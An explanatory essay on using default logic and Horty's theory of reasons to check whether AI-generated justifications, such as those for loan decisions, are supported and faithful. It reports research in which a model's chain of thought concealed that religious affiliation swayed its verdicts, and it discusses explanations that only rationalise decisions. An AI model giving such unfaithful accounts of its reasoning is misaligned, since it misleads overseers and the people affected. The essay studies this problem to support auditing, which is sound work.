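# Using formal logics of reasons to check the justifications AI systems give

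## Reasons, justifications and faithfulness

The logic of reasons is a branch of philosophical logic that studies how considerations for and against a conclusion support it, outweigh one another and cancel one another. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, now routinely write out reasons for their answers, including some about loans, diagnoses and job applications. Formal logic offers one way to check those reasons. A checker can ask whether the stated reasons support the verdict, whether they influenced the model's verdict, and whether the model gives them the same weight in other cases. A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others.

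### Reasons, and why their conclusions can fall

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against a conclusion or an action without settling it alone. The wording follows the philosopher T.M. Scanlon, whose phrase "a consideration that counts in favour of" appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). In the entry's example, you have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone. Whether you ought to tell it depends on whether one reason outweighs the other or defeats it in some other way.

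Philosophers call a reason normative when it favours an action, and motivating when someone acts on it. A person may do what a normative reason favours but be motivated by something else. A Chancellor has a normative reason to tax sugary drinks if the tax will reduce child obesity. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she defended it in Parliament with the obesity figures, everything she said could be true and her listeners would still not know why she introduced it.

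It is unclear whether language models have motivating reasons at all. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the question of whether explanations of AI should follow the pattern of human motivating reasons or that of reasons that merely explain an action. Researchers who test language models mostly avoid this question by asking which features of the input caused the output, and these causes need not be motivating reasons.

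Conclusions that rest on reasons are defeasible, which means that one may have to withdraw them on learning more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* contrasts this with deduction, which is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a set of premises Γ entails A (written Γ ⊢ A), then Γ ∪ {B} ⊢ A for any further premise B. Defeasible reasoning does not follow this rule. If you learn that Tweety is a bird, you conclude that Tweety flies. If you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, you withdraw that conclusion, although you still believe that Tweety is a bird.

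In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter explained in *On Reasoning by Default* why ordinary logic handles exceptions such as the penguin badly. The statements that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly contradict one another as soon as there is a penguin. Building the exceptions into the rule (all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and so on) removes the contradiction, but then nobody can conclude that a bird named Tweety flies without first proving that Tweety is not a penguin, an ostrich or anything else on the list. Reiter instead proposed a pattern of inference that begins "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume". Such a rule, called a default rule, lets one conclude B from A unless something interferes.

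### The loan assistant

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. One applicant has a steady income and two missed payments. The model rejects the application, and its output includes the statement that the two missed payments outweigh the steady income.

That statement is a justification, meaning the reasons a system states for its answer. A model can generate one before or after the answer. Text that works toward the answer step by step is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a school problem about finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, computes 13 from the Pythagorean theorem, adds the three lengths, and then answers 30.

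An assistant gives a self-explanation after it gives its answer. For example, the assistant outputs "rejected", a clerk asks why, and the assistant generates some reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to chains of thought. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations generated before the answer (explain-then-predict) and after it (predict-then-explain).

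An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer, though it might still describe the cause correctly. Herrewijnen and colleagues think such an explanation is unlikely to come from real introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as any other text and has no access to information about how it reached its prediction. However, a 2025 paper by Binder and colleagues, cited by Siegel and colleagues, claims that language models can introspect. A chain of thought written before the answer could be a cause of it, but the model may already lean toward an answer and, as Barez and colleagues put it, use the chain only to rationalise its decision.

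Suppose two facts are added to the loan case. The first is that the bank itself caused the missed payments, say through a fault in its payment system. The missed payments then stop counting against the applicant, even though nobody has found anything new in the applicant's favour. The rejection was defeasible, and a fact like this should make the assistant withdraw it.

The other fact is that the applicant's postcode swayed the assistant, which never mentioned postcodes in its justification. This fact concerns the assistant and doesn't change the applicant's creditworthiness. The missed payments may be a good reason to refuse the loan, even though they aren't why the assistant refused it.

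The postcode example is invented, but the behaviour has been observed in real models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. In one pair of applications with identical finances, adding one sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its chain of thought treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one case and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Neither chain of thought cited religion as a factor, and a loan officer reading either one alone would have found nothing odd in it. The average effect was small, with the model approving applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

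### Plausibility, support and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Much later work repeats these definitions. By this definition, the assistant's justification is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the rejection, and the postcode makes it unfaithful however convincing people find it.

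A third property, support, is the main subject of the logic of reasons. A justification has support when its stated reasons, taken together, yield the stated verdict. If missed payments count against lending, income counts in favor of it, and the missed payments outweigh the income, then rejection follows. But it follows only from what the justification takes as given. If the bank's fault is added to the facts, the same two reasons no longer yield a rejection.

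The AI literature uses other terms for support, and these terms cause confusion. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, reserves "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system made it. It credits this distinction to Biran and Cotton. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a similar distinction between explaining how a system arrived at its prediction and justifying why we should believe the prediction is correct. Using "justification" for whatever reasons a system states is more neutral, because it leaves open whether those reasons are good and whether they are the real ones.

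Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought sound when it follows correct standards of reasoning, a property close to support. They say soundness is not strictly required for faithfulness, because a model can reason badly, and an accurate report of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning. A paragraph later, however, they list it among four criteria that they consider jointly necessary. The first position seems right. It also agrees with a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes. She defines faithfulness as concerning the model's decision-making process, and treats whether an explanation gives a correct argument for solving the task as a separate matter.

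A justification can have any one of the three properties without the others. Take the same rejection, with the postcode behind it each time, and vary the text:

- **Plausible only.** The bank sends a courteous letter about the two missed payments, which concedes halfway through a long sentence that a bank fault caused them. A hurried applicant finds it convincing. The letter itself has removed the only reason it gives for refusing, so its reasons do not yield a rejection, and they are not what produced one.
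- **Supported only.** The assistant outputs a string of internal codes. Decoded, they record the missed payments, the income and a bank rule that ranks the first above the second. Rejection follows, but the applicant can make nothing of the codes, and they leave out the postcode.
- **Faithful only.** The assistant outputs "Rejected because of the applicant's postcode." This is true. It convinces nobody, and under the bank's lending rules a postcode has no bearing on credit, so the stated reason yields no verdict at all.

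An auditor would probably learn the most from the last of these texts, and a bank would be the least willing to send it.

The original justification is worse than any of them in one respect, because it is both plausible and supported. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, worry more generally that convincing but wrong explanations create unwarranted confidence in the model. Commercial pressure may make this worse, since according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the demand for user-friendly interfaces pushes developers toward more plausible explanations,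 possibly at the expense of faithful ones.

Each property also needs a different kind of check. Readers have to judge plausibility, and their verdict depends on what they know. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson where a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. Support can be checked on paper, without access to the model, because the check needs only the text, the facts of the case and the rules for weighing them. Reading an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, arguing that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

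They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates a process and therefore loses information, so every explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. Barez and colleagues set a workable standard, under which a chain of thought may skip most of the computation if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another.

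### Two lines of research

The study of defeasible reasoning goes back to Aristotle, who noticed that everyday generalisations hold only "for the most part". In 1949 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart pointed out that exceptional circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the case meets the standard definition of one. Roderick Chisholm argued that if something looks red you may presume that it is red, until you learn that all the light in the room is red. John Pollock developed Chisholm's idea into a theory of reasons and their defeaters. He distinguished reasons that lose to a stronger opposing reason from reasons that, as with the red light, no longer support their conclusion. Computer scientists, meanwhile, needed programs that could act on incomplete information, and *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) gave them a formal system for deriving beliefs that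 later observations may overturn. The philosopher John Horty combined the two approaches in his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He adapted Reiter's default rules into a theory of reasons, in which the premise of a rule is a reason for its conclusion. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) states the principle that Pollock's and Horty's systems share: if X is a reason for Y, and X holds, accept Y unless something has defeated the reason.

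Faithfulness has a shorter history. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to 1985, but the work relevant here began when neural networks became too complicated to read. Many early explanations were heat maps that marked the input words a model supposedly relied on, and researchers tested them by deleting those words to see whether the prediction changed. Later, language models began to explain themselves in prose. Most testers cannot access the true process behind an answer, as Madsen and colleagues point out, so much of the testing became behavioural. Testers change one feature of the input, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the feature. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents what a tester hopes to find as a simple path, P → C → A, in which the prompt P affects the answer A through the chain of thought C. The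 postcode instead affects A directly, without passing through C.

The logicians have no way to detect that shortcut. Nair and Horty say that a logic of reasons need not determine which reasons actually hold, just as ordinary logic need not determine which propositions are true. If we apply such a logic to the assistant's stated reasons and their ranking, we will find that rejection follows, and the corrupt Chancellor's speech would pass the same check.

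The faithfulness researchers lack an account of how reasons combine. Siegel and colleagues inserted a word into the input and scored the explanation 1 if it contained that word and 0 otherwise. This score cannot distinguish "the missed payments outweigh the income" from "the income outweighs the missed payments". Arcuschin and colleagues use a stricter test, which looks for a factor cited as part of the justification, but they count a dismissal such as "not a factor" as a citation. The definition by Barez and colleagues requires a correct description of how the factors relate, and a yes-or-no record of mentions cannot show whether an explanation meets that requirement. The logicians' notation is designed to express relations of defeat and priority among reasons.

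Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, find little overlap between the fields that try to build ethical AI and the branch of philosophy that studies reasons in general, apart from a few approaches that use reasons explicitly. One of their examples is an agent that donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. Given rules about what counts as a reason, logic can show that eye colour doesn't support the donation, but showing that the agent donated because of eye colour requires an experiment on the agent.

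## How default logic gets from reasons to a verdict

To find out whether a justification has support, a checker has to work out what follows from its reasons. This is hard when the reasons conflict. A steady income and two missed payments, for example, support opposite conclusions, and ordinary deduction provides no way to choose between them. Horty's theory takes a set of facts, a set of default rules and an ordering of those rules by strength, and uses them to calculate a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could accept together. Some inputs yield several such sets, and a few yield none.

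### Facts, rules and priorities

In Reiter's original system, a default rule is written A : C / B. It lets someone who believes A also believe B, provided that C is consistent with everything else they believe. As Andersen and Rendsvig explain in *Believing in Default Rules*, Horty uses only the rules in which C and B are the same, and shortens them to A → B. The rule that birds fly becomes Bird → Flies. This arrow allows exceptions, so it is weaker than the "if … then" of ordinary logic.

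The simplest version of the theory uses a fixed priority ordering of default rules. Its input is a triple ⟨W, D, <⟩, where W is the set of facts, D is the set of default rules, and δ < δ′ means rule δ′ is stronger than rule δ. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty lists specificity (penguins are a special kind of bird), reliability, authority and our own reasoning as possible sources of these priorities. In the fuller theory, rules can also set other rules' priorities or exclude those rules from consideration.

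The ordering is transitive, and no rule outranks itself. It may leave two rules unranked relative to each other because they are equally strong or cannot be compared. It contains no numbers, so two weak rules cannot add up to beat a strong one unless someone writes a further rule for the combination.

### Testing a set of rules

A scenario, S, is any subset of D: the rules that a reasoner might decide to rely on. Most scenarios are bad choices. To test one, take the facts, add the conclusions of the rules in S (written Conc(S)), and sort all the rules in D by these definitions:

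- A rule δ is triggered if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ). In words, the facts and the conclusions reached so far entail its premise.
- It is conflicted if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ). The reasoner already has to deny its conclusion.
- It is defeated if some triggered rule δ′ is stronger (δ < δ′) and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ). This is rebutting defeat, in which a stronger reason supports a conflicting conclusion.
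- It is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

On the simple definition, a scenario S is proper when it contains all and only the rules that are binding relative to it, that is, when S = Binding(S). The reasoner then believes everything that follows from W ∪ Conc(S), and logicians call this set of beliefs an extension.

Conflict and defeat look alike, but only defeat depends on the strength of the rules. Conflict stops a reasoner from accepting two rules that contradict each other. A triggered rule can defeat a weaker opposing rule even if the triggered rule is not in the scenario S, so a reasoner cannot escape a strong objection by leaving it out.

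### Tweety and Nixon

Suppose Tweety is a penguin, and all penguins are birds. The bird rule is Bird → Flies, and the stronger penguin rule is Penguin → ¬Flies. These two rules give four scenarios, and both rules are triggered in all four because the facts alone entail that Tweety is a penguin and a bird.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Bird rule | Penguin rule | No |
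| Bird rule | Penguin rule | Bird rule | None | No |
| Penguin rule | Bird rule | Bird rule | Penguin rule | Yes |
| Both rules | Both rules | Bird rule | None | No |

Only the set containing just the penguin rule yields exactly the rules it contains, so the reasoner concludes that Tweety does not fly. Without the definition of defeat, the set containing just the bird rule would also have passed this test.

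The other standard example concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. The rules are Quaker → Pacifist and Republican → ¬Pacifist. Both are triggered, and because neither outranks the other, neither is ever defeated. If you accept the Quaker rule, the Republican rule becomes conflicted and is no longer binding, so the Quaker rule alone is a proper scenario. The Republican rule alone is proper for the same reason. The empty scenario is not proper because both rules are binding relative to it, and accepting both leads to a contradiction. That leaves two proper scenarios, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

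### The loan, line by line

Let I stand for the applicant's steady income and M for the missed payments. The assistant's statement that the missed payments outweigh the income supplies both facts and a ranking. The rejection then follows in seven steps:

1. The facts are W = {I, M}. The income rule is I → Approve, the payments rule is M → ¬Approve, and the payments rule is stronger.
2. Propose the scenario S that contains only the payments rule. Then Conc(S) = {¬Approve}.
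3. W contains both I and M, so both rules are triggered.
4. W ∪ Conc(S) entails ¬Approve, so the income rule is conflicted. It does not entail Approve, so the payments rule is not.
5. The payments rule is triggered, is stronger than the income rule and has the opposite conclusion, so it defeats the income rule. No rule outranks the payments rule.
6. Only the payments rule is binding. Binding(S) = S, and S is proper.
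7. The extension is everything that follows from {I, M, ¬Approve}, and it includes the rejection.

The other three scenarios fail. The empty one leaves out the payments rule, which is binding. The income rule alone fails because the payments rule defeats it. Accepting both rules gives a contradiction, so both are conflicted. Rejection is therefore the only verdict these inputs allow, so the justification has support.

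Small changes to the input change the result. The same calculation yields approval if the ranking is reversed. It also does so if M is removed, because the payments rule is then never triggered.

### Why the simple definitions are preliminary

Horty warns that the condition S = Binding(S) is almost right but allows circular reasoning. For example, there might be no facts and only one rule, A → A. If you accept the rule, you believe A, which triggers the rule. Nothing conflicts with the rule or defeats it, so the scenario containing it meets the condition, even though the only reason to believe A is A itself.

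The stricter definition, which Andersen and Rendsvig reproduce from an appendix to Horty's book, builds the scenario in stages. Stage zero is empty. Each later stage consists of the rules that the previous stage triggers, except any that are conflicted or defeated relative to the full scenario S. S is proper if the stages together contain exactly the rules in S. The rule A → A is never included, because nothing at stage zero triggers it. The payments rule enters at stage one, since M is among the facts. A checker for machine-written explanations should probably use the strict definition, because an explanation that assumes its own conclusion could pass the simple one.

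Horty also revises the definition of defeat late in the book. He keeps the simple one until then because it handles a wide variety of ordinary examples more simply. But it compares a rule with stronger rules only one at a time. For example, suppose a bank can fund only two of three applicants, Ann, Bo and Cal. A rule recommends each of them, and Cal's is the weakest. Under the simple definition, the bank may fund Ann and Cal, because neither Ann's rule nor Bo's excludes Cal by itself, and Bo's rule is conflicted once the bank has committed the money to Ann and Cal. The revised definition lets a set of stronger rules jointly defeat a weaker one. Ann's and Bo's rules together exclude Cal, so the bank has to fund Ann and Bo.

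The revision has an awkward consequence of its own. An underling receives orders from three officers. The lowest-ranking officer orders A, the middle one orders B, and the highest-ranking one orders the underling not to do B if he does A. He cannot do both A and B. One proper scenario has him do B, which leaves the top officer's order untriggered. In another he does A, which triggers the top order, which in turn overrides the middle officer's order, and that was the only obstacle to doing A. (The simple definition excludes this second scenario, because there the middle order defeats the lowest one outright.)

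Horty finds allowing A counterintuitive, but Andersen and Rendsvig, who judge scenarios as wholes, think allowing A is the only reasonable outcome. People who agree on the facts, the rules and the ranking can still disagree about the verdict, so a checker's report should state which definition it used.

Some theories have no proper scenario. Horty's example has a rule that supports A unconditionally and a stronger rule A → ¬A. If you accept A, you trigger the stronger rule, which defeats the first. If you don't, the first rule is undefeated and you should have accepted A. One could ban such cycles, generalise the definition of a proper scenario, or accept that some theories have none.

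### When the reasons leave more than one verdict

Suppose the assistant had written only "Rejected because of two missed payments", and the bank has no policy on whether missed payments matter more than income. Without a ranking, the loan case has the same structure as the Nixon case. One proper scenario contains the income rule and leads to approval, and the other contains the payments rule and leads to rejection. Whether the assistant's justification has support then depends on how we treat multiple scenarios, and Horty considers several options.

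One option is to choose one of the proper scenarios. Horty calls this sensible, but hard to turn into a general account of what follows from what. Under this option the rejection passes, but so would an approval citing the income. The assistant could therefore reject one applicant and accept an identical one, and a checker would have to compare the two cases to notice the problem, because each justification would look fine alone.

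The credulous option gives some weight to any conclusion that appears in at least one extension. Horty dismisses the crude form as crazy, because one would have to believe both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he isn't. A milder form treats each conclusion as merely believable. For actions, the credulous option yields conflicting duties, so the bank both ought to approve and ought not to. The claim that there is good reason to reject passes as a justification, but the same calculation also gives good reason to approve. Denying that, or calling rejection the only defensible outcome, would make an explanation fail.

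The third option, usually called skeptical, accepts only what all the extensions share. It supports neither conclusion in the Nixon case and neither verdict in the unranked loan case. Under this option, the assistant's reasons don't support the rejection until it adds that the missed payments outweigh the income.

The skeptical option seems the best default for auditing explanations, because it shows the gap that a rejected applicant would ask about. It works less well for making the decision, since a bank that waits for its reasons to agree is in practice turning the applicant down. Richmond Thomason, who reviewed Horty's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that neither the credulous nor the skeptical approach suits an agent choosing among plans. Such an agent has to settle on a specific plan, and what the alternatives have in common may not be a coherent plan.

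The skeptical option also has trouble with floating conclusions, which different extensions support with incompatible arguments. In one of Horty's examples, you want to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but you will lose the deposit unless you inherit at least half a million dollars. Your parents have half a million each. Your brother says that he will get Father's money and you will get Mother's. Your sister says that she will get Mother's money and you will get Father's. Both siblings are reliable. Each sibling's story gives one extension, and you inherit half a million in both. So on the skeptical option, you should conclude that you will get the money.

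Horty doubts that you should, since the siblings contradict each other about both parents and could both be wrong. If the extensions must share the argument as well as the conclusion, the inheritance no longer follows. But this stricter requirement gives the wrong answer in an example Horty takes from Henry Prakken. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland and has a Norwegian name, and it seems fine to conclude that he likes ice skating whether he is Dutch or Norwegian. Horty leaves open how to tell when a conclusion supported by different arguments in different extensions should be accepted.

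The bad kind could easily arise in lending. Suppose one credit agency reports that an applicant defaulted on a car loan but paid off a credit card, while another reports the reverse. Each agency contradicts the default that the other reports, so possibly neither happened, and "Either way, there was a default" is not a safe ground for rejection. A checker that looks only for conclusions shared by all extensions would still accept this explanation.

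A skeptical checker, which accepts whatever belongs to every extension, would accept any statement when there are no extensions, because no extension exists that could leave the statement out. Horty calls it benign for a skeptic to tolerate theories that have no proper scenario and therefore no extension. In automated checking, this is benign only if the program reports separately that there are no extensions.

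### Reasons as premises of triggered rules

So far the theory describes how to draw conclusions. It becomes a theory of reasons when we add the claim that reasons are the premises of triggered default rules. Nair and Horty point out that Pollock used "reason" for both a rule and its premise, which causes some confusion. Horty uses it only for the premise. The applicant's missed payments are a reason to reject because of the rule that connects missed payments to rejection.

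Triggering matters because a rule about missed payments gives a bank no reason to reject someone who has never missed one. A reason that is defeated is still a reason. In the loan case, the income rule is defeated but remains triggered, so the income is still a reason to approve. This fits the ordinary idea that a reason counts for something without settling the matter. It also lets a checker fault an explanation that reaches the right verdict but denies there was any reason against it.

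In *Free choice reasons* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Bonevac adapts a medieval puzzle to argue that the theory mishandles reasons that leave a choice open. Suppose I promised you a horse, and I own two, Blackie and Tawny. My promise is a reason to give you Blackie or Tawny. It also seems to be some reason to give you Blackie in particular, since that would keep the promise, and the same is true of Tawny. If we add the rules Promise → Blackie and Promise → Tawny, both are triggered. I could give you both horses, so the rules don't conflict, and neither defeats the other. The only proper scenario therefore contains both rules, and the theory implies that I ought to give you both horses, though I promised only one. Bonevac calls this the Greedy Reasons Problem.

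Bonevac's solution is to count the promise as a reason to give you Blackie if, given the promise, handing over Blackie would normally meet the minimal demands of reason. Handing over Tawny would meet them too, but it doesn't follow that I should give you both. The drawback is that reasons no longer imply obligations, even defeasibly. Instead, obligations defeasibly imply reasons. A checker built on his account could establish that a rejection was reasonable, but it could not show from the stated reasons alone that the bank ought to reject.

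Horty can resist this, because the greedy result appears only after someone adds the separate rules for Blackie and Tawny. With the single rule Promise → (Blackie or Tawny), the theory implies that I should give you one or the other, and that either will do. It doesn't imply that the promise is a reason to give you Blackie, but Horty can accept that. Nair and Horty report his view that one can explain how reasons support conclusions without any logic for deriving reasons from other reasons.

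They illustrate the issue with a case about money. I have $15, I have promised $5 to a friend and $5 to charity, and a film costs $7. I ought not to see the film. Many philosophers think every such "ought" needs a reason of its own, and would try to derive a reason against the film. In Horty's theory the two promises lead to two payments, which leave $5, too little for the film. This seems enough for checking verdicts, but it is less satisfactory for checking an explanation such as "my promise was a reason to give Blackie", which sounds true but can't be confirmed within the theory.

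Andersen and Rendsvig raise a different objection, that untriggered rules have no influence. In their example, you and your aunt Petunia are the only guests invited to a wedding. If she goes, you have a reason to go because you enjoy her company, and if she doesn't, you have a reason to go because otherwise there would be no guests. You don't know whether she is going, so neither rule is triggered and Horty's theory yields no conclusion, although you should obviously attend. An explanation of the form "whichever is true, approve" would fail the check for the same reason, even if it were sensible.

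Andersen and Rendsvig's remedy is to let a reasoner who accepts the rule A → B believe the plain conditional "if A then B" even when A is unknown. This gives the right answer about the wedding, but it has a drawback, which they acknowledge. Someone who accepts that struck matches light will believe, before learning anything about damp, that a wet match will light if struck. The remedy may be stronger than the problem requires. Some input/output logics, which they also discuss, allow reasoning by cases about the wedding without leading to the belief about matches.

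A more basic limit is that, as Bonevac notes, a default rule in Horty's system can never be the conclusion of an argument. A checker can use the payments rule to derive "reject", but someone has to supply that rule, whether from the bank's policy, the law or the explanation itself. Thomason adds, in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that nobody has a good account of how a rational agent would learn such rules. The difficulty is telling an exception to a rule from evidence against it. If an applicant with two missed payments gets a loan and repays it in full, the bank might call her an exception. After a hundred such applicants, it should doubt the rule, but the theory doesn't determine when that doubt should begin.

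## Reasons that cancel or rank other reasons

The loan calculation took the bank's ranking of missed payments above income as given, though a rejected applicant could fairly ask for the reason behind it. The calculation also cannot use the discovery that the bank caused the missed payments, because this fact only stops the payments from counting and doesn't favour approval. Horty handles both problems by letting some default rules draw conclusions about other default rules. *Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic* (2018) calls his framework broader than two rival logics of reasons, because it covers reasoning about how strong reasons are as well as which ones to consider at all.

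### Reasoning about which rule is stronger

Pollock, like many philosophers, treated the strength of a reason as fixed. Nair and Horty point out that people often argue about how strong reasons are. If someone doubted that a meteorologist's forecast deserves more trust than a passer-by's, you would offer reasons, and you might need further reasons to support those.

To represent such arguments, Horty gives every rule a name and treats δ < δ′ as an ordinary sentence, which can be one of the facts or the conclusion of a default rule. The theory no longer needs a separate ordering, so ⟨W, D, <⟩ becomes ⟨W, D⟩. He adds two axioms to W: if δ < δ′, then not δ′ < δ; and if δ < δ′ and δ′ < δ″, then δ < δ″.

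Each scenario S now implies its own ordering <ₛ, where δ <ₛ δ′ when W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ δ < δ′. Then S is a proper scenario of ⟨W, D⟩ exactly when it is a proper scenario, in the earlier sense, of ⟨W, D, <ₛ⟩. The ordering helps to decide which rules to accept, and the accepted rules supply the ordering. A checker can handle this mutual dependence by taking each candidate set of rules, working out the ordering it implies, and discarding the set if it fails under that ordering.

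A legal dispute over a ship shows the method at work. It comes from Thomas Gordon's 1993 study of legal argument, which Nair and Horty also credit with some of the techniques Horty uses. A lender has taken possession of a ship as security for a loan but has not filed the required documents. The question is whether the lender's claim is "perfected", meaning good against the borrower's other creditors. Two statutes disagree, and two legal principles bear on which statute wins:

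- **Code rule** (Uniform Commercial Code): Possession → Perfected.
- **Act rule** (Ship Mortgage Act): ¬Filed → ¬Perfected.
- **Later-law rule:** the Code is more recent → (Act rule < Code rule).
- **Higher-law rule:** the Act is federal and the Code is state law → (Code rule < Act rule).

With only the first three rules, the facts trigger the later-law rule and nothing opposes it, so every proper scenario contains it and ranks the Code rule above the Act rule. The Code rule then defeats the Act rule, so the lender's claim is perfected.

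Adding the higher-law rule produces a deadlock over how to rank the Code rule and the Act rule. The later-law and higher-law rules imply opposite rankings, which contradict each other by the first axiom, and neither of these two principles outranks the other. One proper scenario contains the later-law rule and the Code rule, and the other contains the higher-law rule and the Act rule. Mixed scenarios are not proper because, for example, accepting the higher-law rule ranks the Code rule below the Act rule, which opposes it.

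If a court has held that the later-law principle prevails, we can add a fifth rule, ⊤ → (higher-law rule < later-law rule). The symbol ⊤ stands for something trivially true, so this rule is always triggered. The only proper scenario then contains the Code rule, the later-law rule and the fifth rule, and the claim is perfected. If the court had held the opposite, we would conclude by the same steps that the claim is unperfected.

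A bank could have a rule that payments missed in the past year outrank income, or infer its rankings from past decisions. The ranking then varies with the facts of the case, which is why *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes such priorities as context-dependent. But the assistant might just assert that missed payments matter more. Formally, this is another rule, with the always-true premise ⊤, and it supports the rejection just as well as a bank policy would, so whoever sets up the checker has to decide in advance whose ranking rules count.

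### Losing a reason without gaining an opposing one

The payments rule rebuts the income rule by supporting the opposite verdict. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001) defines an undercutting defeater as one that attacks the connection between a reason and its conclusion. If P is a defeasible reason for Q, an undercutting defeater gives you a reason to doubt that P wouldn't be true unless Q were true. Red lighting undercuts the inference that an object is red because it looks red, but it gives you no reason to think the object is some other colour, because red objects look red in red light too.

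Pollock drew this distinction in 1970. In *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, Prakken and Horty report that something like it appeared independently in 1979, in the "uncancel" links of Scott Fahlman's semantic networks, and that the formal treatments then left it out for simplicity until Pollock's insistence brought it back.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who cites Pollock, described a similar pattern in practical decisions. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers an excellent education and a more varied group of friends, but it is expensive, and Colin worries that choosing it would undermine his support for public education. He has promised his wife that, in decisions about their son's education, he will consider only the son's interests. The promise is a reason to leave the worry about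 public education out of the decision, not a reason to choose the school. It would equally exclude a wish to impress Colin's colleagues, even though that wish favours the school. Raz calls the promise a second-order, or exclusionary, reason.

It is less clear what Colin has to do about the excluded worry. Hatzistavrou (2012) writes in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons* that Raz appears to mean that Colin should not be motivated by it, although some critics think Raz is also committed to a view about what Colin may consider. On the motivational reading, Colin can think about public education as much as he likes, as long as it doesn't motivate him. An instruction to a loan assistant to disregard postcodes has the same ambiguity. If the instruction concerns what motivates the assistant, reading the justification can't show whether the assistant complied.

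*Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues that exclusionary reasons have at most a limited role, because excluding moral reasons conflicts with an attractive account of moral motivation. It argues that other relations among reasons, such as outweighing and disabling, are compatible with that account. One could accept this objection to Raz and still use Horty's formal treatment of exclusion, which resembles disabling because a rule that is out of consideration supplies no reason at all.

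### Taking a rule out of consideration

Pollock treats undercutting as a separate form of defeat. Horty's later theory has only rebutting defeat, and he handles undercutting by changing the condition for triggering a rule. He adds a predicate, Out, to the language, where Out(δ) means that rule δ is out of consideration. Facts and default rules can both contain such statements. A scenario S excludes δ when W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Out(δ). A rule δ is then triggered only if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ), as before, and S does not exclude δ.

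Horty's version of the red object involves a reliable friend and two drugs. Drug 1 makes everything look red, and drug 2 is an antidote to drug 1. There are four rules:

- δ₁: Looks red → Red
- δ₂: Friend says it isn't red → ¬Red (stronger than δ₁)
- δ₃: Drug 1 → Out(δ₁)
- δ₄: Drug 2 → Out(δ₃)

| What you know | Proper scenario | Conclusion about the colour |
|---|---|---|
| It looks red | δ₁ | Red |
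| It looks red, and your friend says it isn't | δ₂ | Not red |
| It looks red, and you took drug 1 | δ₃ | None |
| It looks red, and you took both drugs | δ₁ and δ₄ | Red |

The friend's statement outweighs the object's appearance, but the appearance is still a reason to think the object is red. After drug 1, the appearance is no longer a reason at all. The antidote removes the rule that had removed δ₁, without adding any evidence about the colour.

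Colin's promise works like drug 1. A general rule, ¬Welfare(δ) → Out(δ), excludes any rule that does not concern his son's welfare. It excludes the rule about public education, so the rule about a good education favours the private school unopposed.

### When the bank caused the missed payments

The same method can handle the bank's error. Let B be the fact that a fault in the bank's payment system caused both missed payments. We then add a fault rule, B → Out(payments rule).

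1. The facts are I (steady income), M (missed payments) and B. The payments rule still outranks the income rule.
2. Propose the scenario S that contains the income rule and the fault rule. Then Conc(S) = {Approve, Out(payments rule)}.
3. S excludes the payments rule, which is therefore not triggered, even though M is still true.
4. The facts trigger the income rule. The payments rule was the only stronger rule against it, and a rule that isn't triggered can't defeat anything.
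5. The facts also trigger the fault rule, and nothing opposes it.
6. Binding(S) = S, so S is proper, and approval follows.

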